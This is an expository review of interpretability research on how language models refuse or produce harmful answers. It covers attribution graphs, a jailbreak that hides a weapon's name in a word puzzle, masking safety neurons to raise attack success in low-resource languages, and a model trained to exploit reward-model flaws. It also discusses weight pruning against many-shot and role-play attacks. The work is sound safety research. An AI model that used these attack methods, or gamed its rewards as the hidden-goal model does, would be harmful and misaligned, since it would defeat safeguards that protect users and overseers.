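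The method treats the effect as linear, which it often is not. Suppose a target passes on only the part of its input above 1, and the input falls from 3 to 0. The output falls by 2, but the gradient at the starting point is 1, so the estimated fall is 3. If the input instead rises from 0 to 3, the gradient at the starting point is 0, so the method misses the connection.

Arora and colleagues compared two ways of reducing this error. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two values, ten in their tests. RelP replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when calculating the gradient, and needs only one pass. RelP found better circuits in almost every setting. They also found that direct connections, which exclude effects passing through other MLP neurons, gave more faithful circuits than connections that included those effects.

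### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) present a different solution in *Circuit Tracing*. They build a substitute for the model in which the connections between features are linear, then draw those connections as an attribution graph.

The substitute relies on transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input using a small number of active features. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only redescribes the activity at one point in the network. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

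For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the model's normalisation factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each of the others. Because the transcoder's imitation is imperfect, they add error nodes that make up the difference. The substitute then produces exactly the model's output on that prompt. Error nodes feed later features but have no inputs of their own, so nobody can trace a route back through them.

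The strength of the edge from source s to target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activity and w(s→t) measures how well the source's output matches what the target reads. The weight covers every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads that does not pass through another feature. Adding up a target's incoming edges gives its total input.

In an invented example, a feature for dangerous requests becomes active when its total input exceeds 1. A feature for toxic gas has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2.0. A feature for instructions contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, a feature for fiction contributes 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, and an error node adds 0.4. The total is 2.4, so the dangerous-requests feature has an activity of 2.4. Without the gas feature, the total would be 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the activity would fall to zero.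 Removing a source feature can therefore reduce activity by more (2.4) than the value of its edge (2.0).

To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs and convert each target's inputs to shares of their total. The gas feature's share of the input to the dangerous-request feature is 2.0 out of 3.6, or 56%. If the dangerous-request feature supplied 40% of the input to the first word of a refusal, the path through both features would have a strength of 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.22. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. They then prune the nodes and edges with the least influence.

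The size of the finished graph depends heavily on how much one prunes. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues obtained these results:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score here is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for. (It is unrelated to the completeness test for circuits, in which a lower score is better.) A graph of the same calculation can have 27 nodes or 236, so a small graph is not evidence that a behaviour is sparse. Two other steps add sparsity. Training penalises the transcoder for having many active features, and at the end researchers group related features by hand so that the published diagram has only a few boxes.

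### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found are better evidence of sparsity, because no auxiliary network imposed it. On subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness when tested in the original model. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the count of 200 includes a neuron twice if it is used at two tokens. These circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features.

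The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, roughly 100 times the 999 edges in a tree joining that many neurons. Even for a simple grammatical task, the best circuit they found was a small set of densely connected neurons.

They also repeated an experiment from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing identified 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's first choice of answer in the expected way. For most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting one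 neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state, so a single neuron can evidently have a large effect on a behaviour that involves hundreds.

Neither task involves harm, and most of what these models do may be sparse. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a result from the interpretability company Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If that is typical, a harmful behaviour that depends on few neurons is not unusual in that respect.

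### How harmful requests lead to refusal

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model will write an advertisement for either product alone, so it has to combine two pieces of information to detect the danger. Its refusals usually begin with "I", and the researchers traced the graph backwards from that word.

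A graph like this describes one prompt. To find connections that hold more widely, Lindsey and colleagues examined the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. They started with a feature that responds to harmful requests in general. Features for particular kinds of harm feed into it, and it feeds into features that promote refusal. The specific features, such as one for backdoors in computer systems, respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general ones respond mostly to conversations between a user and an assistant.

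They then generated graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and were strongly connected to one another. The features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no judgement.

In this account, many specific features converge on a few general ones. Shi and colleagues' diagrams show the opposite, with one feature branching out into many neurons. Some of the difference may come from the direction of the search, because tracing effects forward from a chosen source tends to produce branches, while tracing causes backward from a chosen feature or word tends to produce convergence.

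Lindsey and colleagues also report that routes split and merge in most of their graphs. One feature often influences another both directly and through intermediate features, some edges skip many layers, and almost every prompt involved several mechanisms working in parallel. They consider this structure, which is closer to a web than a tree, normal for the model's computation.

### Where two routes have to meet

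The jailbreak case shows why merging matters. Lindsey and colleagues compared a direct request for instructions to make a weapon with one that hid the weapon's name in a word puzzle. With the direct request, features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. Those features then activated features for dangerous requests, which led the model to refuse.

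The model began to comply with the disguised request before refusing. The graph suggests that the model produced the hidden word through several routes, each promoting part of the spelling, without first forming an internal representation of the whole word. Once the word was in the text, features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were both active. But the features for making the weapon, which combine the two ideas, became active only after the model had restated the request in its answer.

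To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues activated one of the combined features as soon as the word appeared. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Amplifying features for the weapon in general raised the probability of refusal to only 6%. This supports the idea that refusal depended on two routes combining, and that activating the topic alone was not enough. But the artificial activation was ten times the feature's natural level later in the answer, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the combined feature can trigger refusal than that it normally does.

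In another test, Lindsey and colleagues examined a group of features concerned with sentence structure that appeared to contribute to the model's eventual refusal. When they set these features to zero, the model still refused if attention patterns were frozen, but continued to comply if the patterns could change. These features therefore acted mainly by changing attention patterns, an effect that attribution graphs leave out.

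### A hidden goal with two kinds of route

The hidden-goal case concerns a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The training text described a fictional study in which reward models gave high scores for odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Further training rewarded the model for some of these habits but not others. The model also picked up the unrewarded habits, which suggests that it had learned a general strategy of getting high scores from reward models.

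Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost exclusively in passages about the study or the flaws. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active on all 100 when the prompts were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and on only one when they were not. Five related features showed a similar contrast, though one of them was active in only 19% of the conversations.

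The features for reward-model flaws influenced several behaviours, each time together with features for the topic of the conversation. After writing a poem, the model often added a second poem about having written it. The reward-model-flaw features and the poetry features together activated features for adding an afterthought. Suppressing the reward-model-flaw features reduced the probability of the extra poem from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the same features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

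The chocolate habit, which the training had rewarded directly, worked differently. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, the strongest routes to "chocolate" came from general cooking features. The route through the reward-model features was weak, but pushing those features below zero still changed the answer to "vegetables".

So the same features were involved in several undesirable behaviours, and at least one of those behaviours also had a strong route of its own. The chocolate result also shows an intervention changing the answer through a route that normally contributes little.

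### Safety pathways across languages

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read, and most of the examples come from one company's models. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a more automatic approach on three open models in *Who Bridges Safety?*. They investigated why models that refuse harmful requests in English often answer them in languages with less training data, such as Bengali or Swahili.

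Miao and colleagues used a gradient method to rank the neurons in each layer by how much they contributed to refusals of harmful prompts, and again by how much they contributed to normal answers to harmless prompts. They counted neurons near the top of the first ranking but not the second as safety neurons. They then looked for two kinds of link between safety neurons in adjacent layers.

A co-activation link joins neurons that tend to be active on the same harmful prompts. The measure is the phi coefficient, a correlation between two on-off variables:

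Δφ = φ(harmful prompts) − φ(harmless prompts)

To count as a link, a pair of neurons must be active together often enough, have a high and statistically significant φ on harmful prompts, and have a large Δφ. A pair can meet these criteria without one neuron affecting the other, because both might respond to the same earlier signal in the residual stream.

A propagation link does require one neuron to affect another. Miao and colleagues replaced one neuron's activity on harmful prompts with its average on harmless ones and measured how much each safety neuron in the next layer changed. They kept a link if the change was large relative to the second neuron's usual activity and clearly greater than the changes caused by altering random non-safety neurons. Only one attention block lies between MLP neurons in adjacent layers, so this comes close to measuring a direct connection.

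The final pathways include links that qualified through either co-activation or propagation. In Gemma-2-9B, 3,923 links qualified through co-activation and only 108 through propagation, so nearly all of that model's map is based on correlation. Qwen3-8B had more propagation links (1,812), along with 4,773 from co-activation.

Miao and colleagues tested the pathways by setting the neurons in them to values typical of harmless prompts. For comparison, they did the same to random pathways of equal size. The results are attack success rates, the percentage of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. "Shared" refers to the pathways a language has in common with English.

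| Test and model | Unmodified | Random pathways masked | Safety pathways masked | Shared pathways masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench-x, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 34.3% | 60.3% | 52.7% |
| AdvBench-x, Qwen3-8B | 32.5% | 32.7% | 82.7% | 91.7% |
| MultiJail, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 41.2% | 61.2% | 53.7% |
| MultiJail, Qwen3-8B | 43.9% | 45.1% | 77.4% | 79.0% |

The difference from the random pathways is large, so the selected neurons clearly matter for refusal in both models. It is much less certain whether the links between them matter, because masking changes the neurons themselves. A more informative control would have masked safety neurons that were not on any link.

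The Qwen3-8B results are also hard to explain by a simple pathway. The shared pathways are a subset of the safety pathways, yet masking the subset weakened refusal more than masking the whole set. If every link helped the model refuse, masking the whole set should have weakened refusal at least as much.

Fine-tuning compares neurons and links more directly. In Gemma-2-9B, updating only the pathways reduced the attack success rate on MultiJail to 2.3%, while updating all the safety neurons reduced it to 2.9%. The gap was larger in Qwen3-8B, where the figures were 8.3% and 23.7%. But updating only the co-activation pathways in that model gave 23.5%, even though they made up 4,773 of the 5,038 pathways. It is unclear why adding the remaining 265 should make such a difference.

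### What the maps leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model was doing. They don't show that most harmful behaviour has a readable circuit, because the method would be more likely to fail on a diffuse behaviour.

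Some of the method's failures involve harmful requests. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a request for malicious software when the request was written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated the refusal features.

Frozen attention is an equally serious problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them when the user first announced a harmful purpose. Features that detected harm interacted with a refusal feature and shifted the attention heads away from the correct answer. Reducing that one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. A single feature therefore had a large effect, but a standard attribution graph would not explain the mechanism,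 because it takes the attention pattern as given.

Graphs also omit features that are inactive on the prompt. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that such features can still matter for refusal in two open models.

Comparing graphs across prompts is also difficult, because features are often narrower than the ideas researchers want to track. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Two prompts might therefore appear to use different circuits only because the transcoder has split one idea into several features. The circuits themselves may also differ between tasks. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* reports that the structure of these graphs can predict reasoning errors, but that the predictive patterns vary by type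 of task.

The apparent depth of a pathway also depends on the tool. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. In another example, the per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose workings are known, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a deep chain with a sum of shallow connections that gives the same output. The usual penalty for active features encouraged this replacement. A graph with short, parallel routes may therefore describe a model that works through many successive steps.

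Interventions in the original model can reveal some of these errors. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time, the graph's estimates of influence agreed fairly well with the effects on later features, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The substitute also matched the model reasonably well one layer after an intervention, but much worse over many layers. Long pathways are thus the least reliable part of the graph, which limits its use in settling whether behaviour travels through them.

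Anthropic has since given complete maps a lower priority. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks in terms of components and their interactions, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real incidents and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. These reasons are practical, so the change is weak evidence about whether most behaviours reduce to a short list of parts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

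## What a tree-shaped map would and would not establish

Shi and colleagues draw harmful behaviour as a tree, whereas the routes that Lindsey and colleagues traced both split and merge. A tree rules out most of the ways components could connect, so it has definite implications for the effect of removing one. A tree-shaped drawing is weak evidence that the network has this structure, because some searches would produce one from almost any network.

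### Trees, cascades and graphs

A directed graph consists of nodes and the arrows between them. In a map of a neural network, the nodes are components, and an arrow from A to B means that A has an effect on B that doesn't pass through any other node on the map. Transformers compute their layers in order, so the arrows never lead back to an earlier node, which makes the graph acyclic. The nodes with arrows into B are B's parents.

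In a tree, every node has exactly one parent except the root, which has none. Branches can split but never rejoin, so there is only one route from the root to any given node. Researchers use "cascade" more loosely, usually for a signal that advances in stages, with each layer affecting only the next. A node in a cascade can have several parents. In a general directed acyclic graph, nodes can also have several parents, and arrows can skip any number of layers.

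| Structure | Removing one node | Removing every node in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Everything below the node loses its signal, and other branches do not change | Every branch that passes through the layer stops |
| Cascade | Nodes below it may keep going on input from other parents | The signal stops completely |
| General graph | Nodes below it may keep going on input from other parents | Some of the signal may survive by skipping the layer |

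A behaviour's pathways form a tree only if they have a single origin and never rejoin, and these two conditions need different experiments. Suppose node D receives 5 from B and 3 from C. Removing B leaves D with 3, whereas in a tree B would be D's only parent and removing it would leave D with nothing. Removing nodes in the middle is therefore a good test of whether routes merge. Removing the root doesn't test this, because if everything starts from one root, removing it silences the whole graph whether or not the routes merge.

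A tree with n nodes has n − 1 arrows. If every node can be reached from the root, the amount of merging is

merging edges = arrows − (nodes − 1)

By this measure, the subject-verb agreement circuits that Arora and colleagues traced have about 99,000 merging edges. Routes in a language model must also merge eventually because they all affect the same output. At most, a tree could describe how harmful content spreads before the model produces its answer.

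### How a search draws a tree from a dense network

Suppose zeroing one source changes four neurons in the next layer by 5, 4, 3 and 2. A search that keeps only the two largest changes will show two branches, which account for 64% of the total change (9 of 14), and omit the other two affected neurons.

In another network, the changes might be 11, 1, 1 and 1. The drawing would again show two branches, but they would account for 86% of the change. One measure of the difference is the effective number of neurons involved, which is the square of the total change divided by the sum of the squared changes. It is 3.6 in the first network (196/54) and 1.6 in the second (196/124). The effect is spread almost evenly in the first network and concentrated in the second, even though the two drawings are identical.

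The same thing happens in every later layer. If the search keeps five neurons per layer, the drawing will have five per layer, whether the source affected five or all 14,000. Shi and colleagues select neurons this way and describe "deliberately filtering out benign units and irrelevant background connections", so their drawings cannot rule out diffuse activity. It would be much more informative to graph how much of the total change the top neurons account for as the number kept increases.

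The lines between later neurons are also uncertain, because the feature influence score is calculated for individual neurons rather than pairs. It can rank the neurons in layer 6, but it doesn't show which neuron in layer 5 is the parent of each one.

### What the effects of one source leave open

Suppose zeroing a source changes one neuron in each of five later layers. The source must be the parent of the earliest neuron. The second neuron's parent could be either the source or the first neuron, the third has three possible parents, and so on. This gives 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 possible trees, and with suitable connection strengths each would produce the same five changes. Graphs in which routes merge add many more possibilities.

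If each layer could read only from the layer before it, the five neurons would have to form a single chain. The residual stream creates the ambiguity by letting any later layer read directly what the source wrote.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) provides an example from Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on records of gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov zeroed SAE features one at a time and measured how later features changed using Cohen's d, the average change divided by its standard deviation. Zeroing a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 reduced a related feature in layer 5 (d = −3.84), and zeroing the layer-5 feature reduced a cell-division feature in layer 17 (d = −2.66). Zeroing the layer-0 feature also reduced the layer-17 feature (d = −2.30), which Kendiukhov interprets as a "skip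 connection" that bypasses layer 5.

A simple chain would give the same result, because removing the first feature in a chain weakens the last. To detect a bypass, one would have to zero the layer-0 feature while holding the layer-5 feature at its usual value and see whether the layer-17 feature still changed.

### Whether silencing the root is enough

In Shi and colleagues' comparisons, altering the later neurons as well as the sources added a lot to the effect of altering the sources alone. We would not expect this if the pathways formed a tree whose root had been fully silenced. Harmful content may be reaching the later neurons from outside the chosen sources, through routes that merge with the traced ones.

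A gap can also appear in a perfect tree if the intervention weakens the signal without removing it. Suppose the signal starts at 10 and each intervention halves it. Intervening only at the root leaves 5, while intervening at the root and in each of the next two layers leaves 1.25. The gap arises because the signal is halved three times instead of once, so we could not infer anything about other inputs from it.

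To separate these explanations, researchers can fully zero the sources and check whether the later neurons still respond more to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. If they do, the information must reach them from somewhere else. TraceRouter's search already records the later neurons' activity with the sources at zero, so this test would mainly require repeating the runs on harmless prompts.

### Two neurons that can each do the job

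A search that removes components one at a time can miss redundant ones. If neurons A and B are each enough to trigger a refusal, removing either one alone leaves the refusal intact, so both look irrelevant even though removing them together would stop it.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares this arrangement, an OR gate, with an AND gate, in which the behaviour needs both neurons. It considers two tests. Noising starts with a harmful prompt and gives one neuron its value from a harmless prompt, to see whether the refusal disappears. Denoising starts with the harmless prompt and gives the neuron its value from the harmful prompt, to see whether a refusal appears.

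| Arrangement | Noising one neuron | Denoising one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough (OR) | No effect | Refusal appears |
| Both neurons are needed (AND) | Refusal disappears | No effect |

A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour by itself. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, lists noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. A study that uses only noising will miss the neurons in the OR gate, because each is sufficient but not necessary, and one that uses only denoising will miss those in the AND gate, because each is necessary but not sufficient.

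The two tests can also give effects of very different sizes for the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which

effect of patching = β × δ

effect of removal = β × α

where β is the component's influence on the output, α is its activity on the prompt under study, and δ is the difference between its activity on that prompt and on the other one. If β is 1 and the component's activity is 0.5 on the prompt under study and 5 on the other, patching changes the output by 4.5 and removing the component changes it by only 0.5. Without further assumptions, neither number puts a limit on the other.

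Testing every group of neurons for redundancy takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Researchers can avoid testing them all by removing neurons one at a time and leaving out any that seem unnecessary, but the result then depends on the order. In the OR gate, whichever of A and B they remove first will seem unnecessary, and the other will then seem essential.

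Redundancy can also make a map look more like a tree than it should, because removing one component at a time tends to undercount the places where pathways merge. If B and C both feed D, but C alone is enough to activate D fully, zeroing B will not change D, and the map will lack the arrow from B to D.

### When an intervention works but the explanation is wrong

A component can be both necessary and sufficient for a harmful behaviour without being specific to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and these effects hold on new examples.

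Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate how much each kind of evidence can support. If activity in a layer predicts refusal, the information is present there, but the layer may not compute the refusal. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, that establishes the effect only under the conditions tested, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks. They put most circuit discovery in this second category. Ablating a circuit shows what that ablation does, but other circuits might explain the behaviour equally well.

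An intervention can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose neuron U has a value of 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but no later component uses it. Neuron V is always 0, but the output would change if V did. A researcher picks a direction that weights U and V equally and copies the activity along it from a harmful prompt to a harmless one. This splits U's difference of 2 between the two neurons, setting both to 1. The output changes because V has changed, so the direction seems to drive the harmful behaviour, even though activity along it has no effect on the output when the model runs normally.

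Makelov and colleagues called this kind of result an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation can still help predict and control a model, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. That may be enough for a defence like TraceRouter, but it is not enough to support a claim about how the unmodified model produces harm.

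### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual standards for a circuit lead to a single answer. They trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

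They then tried to explain each circuit as a combination of simple logic gates. On average, about 536 explanations fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network whose activity matched each algorithm's steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

Many of the 85 circuits presumably overlap, since adding an idle connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. The count therefore probably overstates the number of distinct explanations. Even so, Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by sparsity in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which two minimal explanations are mirror images of each other, so one cannot choose between them by a general preference for simplicity.

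The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This is some reason to hope that language models have fewer alternative explanations, since they have to do many things with the same components. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, its small final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

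Nobody can run an exhaustive search like this on a language model, so the number of circuits that would explain a refusal is unknown. If the toy results carry over, a researcher could find a tree-shaped circuit that passes every standard test in a network that also contains working circuits of other shapes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit and use more varied interventions to narrow them down.

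### What a map looks like without selection

The closest thing to an unselected map comes from Geneformer, the single-cell model. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov zeroed, one at a time, all 4,065 layer 5 features that were active often enough to study, and measured the effect on every feature in layers 6, 11 and 17. An effect counted as a link if its Cohen's d was above 0.5 in absolute value and its direction was consistent in more than 70% of cells.

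The map has 1,393,850 links. Each layer has 4,608 features, so a feature in the three later layers has about 100 sources in layer 5 on average. In a tree it could have only one, because a node's ancestors form a single chain with at most one in each layer. The map is still sparse in a sense, with only 2.5% of the possible links, so sparse connections are compatible with a great deal of merging.

This count may include many chance results, because Kendiukhov used only 20 cells. If each feature's changes were normally distributed across cells with a true mean of zero, about 4% of features would pass the threshold for d, though the consistency rule would exclude some of them. The paper reports no comparison with an untrained network, which would have shown how many links to expect by chance.

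Kendiukhov's earlier study is firmer on this point because it used 200 cells. It traced 120 features, 30 in each of four layers, and one feature in layer 16 responded to 93 of them. A tree would allow at most four, one from each source layer. The study's totals are less reliable, because it reports 52,116 links overall but its counts for the four source layers add up to about 165,000.

Effects also lasted through the whole network. Zeroing a feature in layer 0 significantly changed about 200 features in each of the next five layers, on average, and still changed 58 in layer 17. One layer-0 feature affected 8,028 later features. A map of its influence that kept only the top five features in each of the 17 later layers would show 85 features, about 1% of those affected.

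The links were unevenly distributed. In the exhaustive map, 1.8% of the features had more than 1,000 links each, while the median was 284. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no biological label. The earlier study selected its sources for their good labels, so it would have missed these eight. A search that keeps only features with a recognisably harmful meaning could miss important components in the same way.

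Kendiukhov also reports heavy redundancy, based on removing related features together. For three features, the measure was

ratio = |d(all three removed)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

The ratio averaged 0.59 for groups of three and 0.74 for pairs, so removing features together had less effect than the sum of removing each one separately. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that the features carry copies of the same information. But features that can substitute for one another should give ratios above 1, because removing one does little while removing them all does a lot. Low ratios are more typical of features that are all needed for the same result, or that drive one another. It is quite possible that these features drive one another, since each group had features from layers 0, 5 and 11.

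The measure may explain the result by itself. Suppose two features have equal effects that simply add up, and that vary independently from cell to cell. Removing both doubles the average change, but the standard deviation grows by a factor of only √2. As d is one divided by the other, the ratio is √2/2, or 0.71. For three features it is √3/3, or 0.58. The reported ratios are very close to these values, so they are weak evidence of redundancy. (This assumes that the standard deviation is that of the changes, as the earlier study's description suggests.)

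Geneformer processes genes, not language, and neither study involves harmful behaviour. The studies still suggest that a map of a transformer will have many hubs and merging routes, and will not look like a tree, when nobody selects the top few components in each layer.

### Comparisons that would test the shape

Shi and colleagues' random-path controls test whether the selected neurons matter for safety, not whether they form a tree. To test the shape, researchers would have to compare it with the shapes the same search finds elsewhere.

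| Comparison | What to do | Result that would support a tree specific to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Random source | Start from equally active neurons in the same layer | The effects are less concentrated |
| Harmless concept | Repeat the whole search for a topic such as cooking | The map is less tree-like, or uses different neurons |
| Untrained network | Repeat it on the same design with random weights | The map is less tree-like |
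| Rewired graph | Keep the number of arrows but reassign where they lead | The real map has fewer nodes with several parents |
| Merging edges | Count them at several cut-offs, including lenient ones | The number stays close to zero |
| Held-out prompts | Find the map on some prompts and test it on others | The same links reappear |

The rewired graph and the count of merging edges require measuring the connections one at a time, but they are worthwhile because some merging happens by chance. If ten arrows land at random on ten neurons, about a quarter of the neurons will have two or more parents. A map with a much smaller share of such neurons would be evidence of a tree.

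Untrained networks are a good control because methods often find structure in them. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an early language model. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activity could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. However, the results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

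The same paper gives a formula for the comparison:

p = (1 + number of control networks that score at least as high) / (number of control networks + 1)

The score could be the share of the total change that comes from the top five neurons in each layer. If none of 20 untrained networks scored at least as high as the real one, p would be 1/21, or 0.048. If three did, p would be 4/21, or 0.19, and the concentration would be unremarkable.

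Each control has to go through the same steps as the real search. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does this with two controls, a random direction that matches the statistics of the model's activity and a direction fitted to shuffled labels. A badly chosen control can be too easy to beat. In *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, shuffling a concept's values across space was useless as a control because it destroyed the smoothness that nearly any network would reproduce. The researchers used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations instead.

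Held-out prompts matter because a map can depend heavily on the inputs. Kendiukhov traced the same set of features in Geneformer on two groups of cells. Features in layer 0 averaged 236 links to layer 5 in the cancer cell line K562, but only 75 in a mixture of cells from human tissues. A map of harmful behaviour drawn from direct requests could change just as much on jailbreaks.

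## How few weights and neurons a harmful behaviour depends on

Researchers can use ablation to test how few weights or neurons a behaviour depends on without mapping any connections. In the most thorough experiment of this kind on harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues found that setting 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero sharply reduces its ability to write such answers.

Wei, Huang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the weights responsible for safe behaviour made up less than 3% of a model. Orgad and colleagues looked instead for the weights that produce the harmful answer once a model has failed to refuse.

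### Choosing the weights

The search starts with 412 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from a version of the model that no longer refuses. Orgad and colleagues calculate how unlikely the model finds each answer,

L = −log p(answer | request)

and give every weight W a signed score, averaged over the pairs:

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

Setting W to zero changes L by roughly −I(W). For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 has a score of −0.01, so setting it to zero would raise L by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer about 1% less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers. Weights with positive scores make harmful answers less likely, so the method leaves them in place.

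Next, they score the weights on 412 harmless instructions and answers. This time they ignore the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction could matter for ordinary use. The set to remove is

S = (top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for harmless answers)

where the minus sign means leaving out any weight that is on both lists.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the candidates were the 0.004% of weights (q), or about 320,000, that best support harmful answers. The subtraction removed any that were also among the 0.07% (p) most important for harmless answers. If the final set was within the reported range of 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, this discarded at least three quarters of the candidates. Most of the weights that best support harmful answers would then be important for harmless ones too, which makes sense because both kinds of answer need grammar and general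 knowledge.

The percentage also depends on the limit set for the harmfulness score. Orgad and colleagues chose p and q to keep as much accuracy as possible on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while holding the harmfulness score below 0.1 on a validation set.

### What the removal changed

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. An automatic classifier scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific answer that fully complied. Pruning (removing the weights) lowered the average score under each of these attacks:

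| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Prompts containing 256 examples of harmful answers | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Further training on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

The hardest test disabled the model's refusals and also supplied the start of the harmful answer. In this test, pruning reduced Llama's harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35, so about half of it remained, and the pruned Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. The models that could no longer refuse often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

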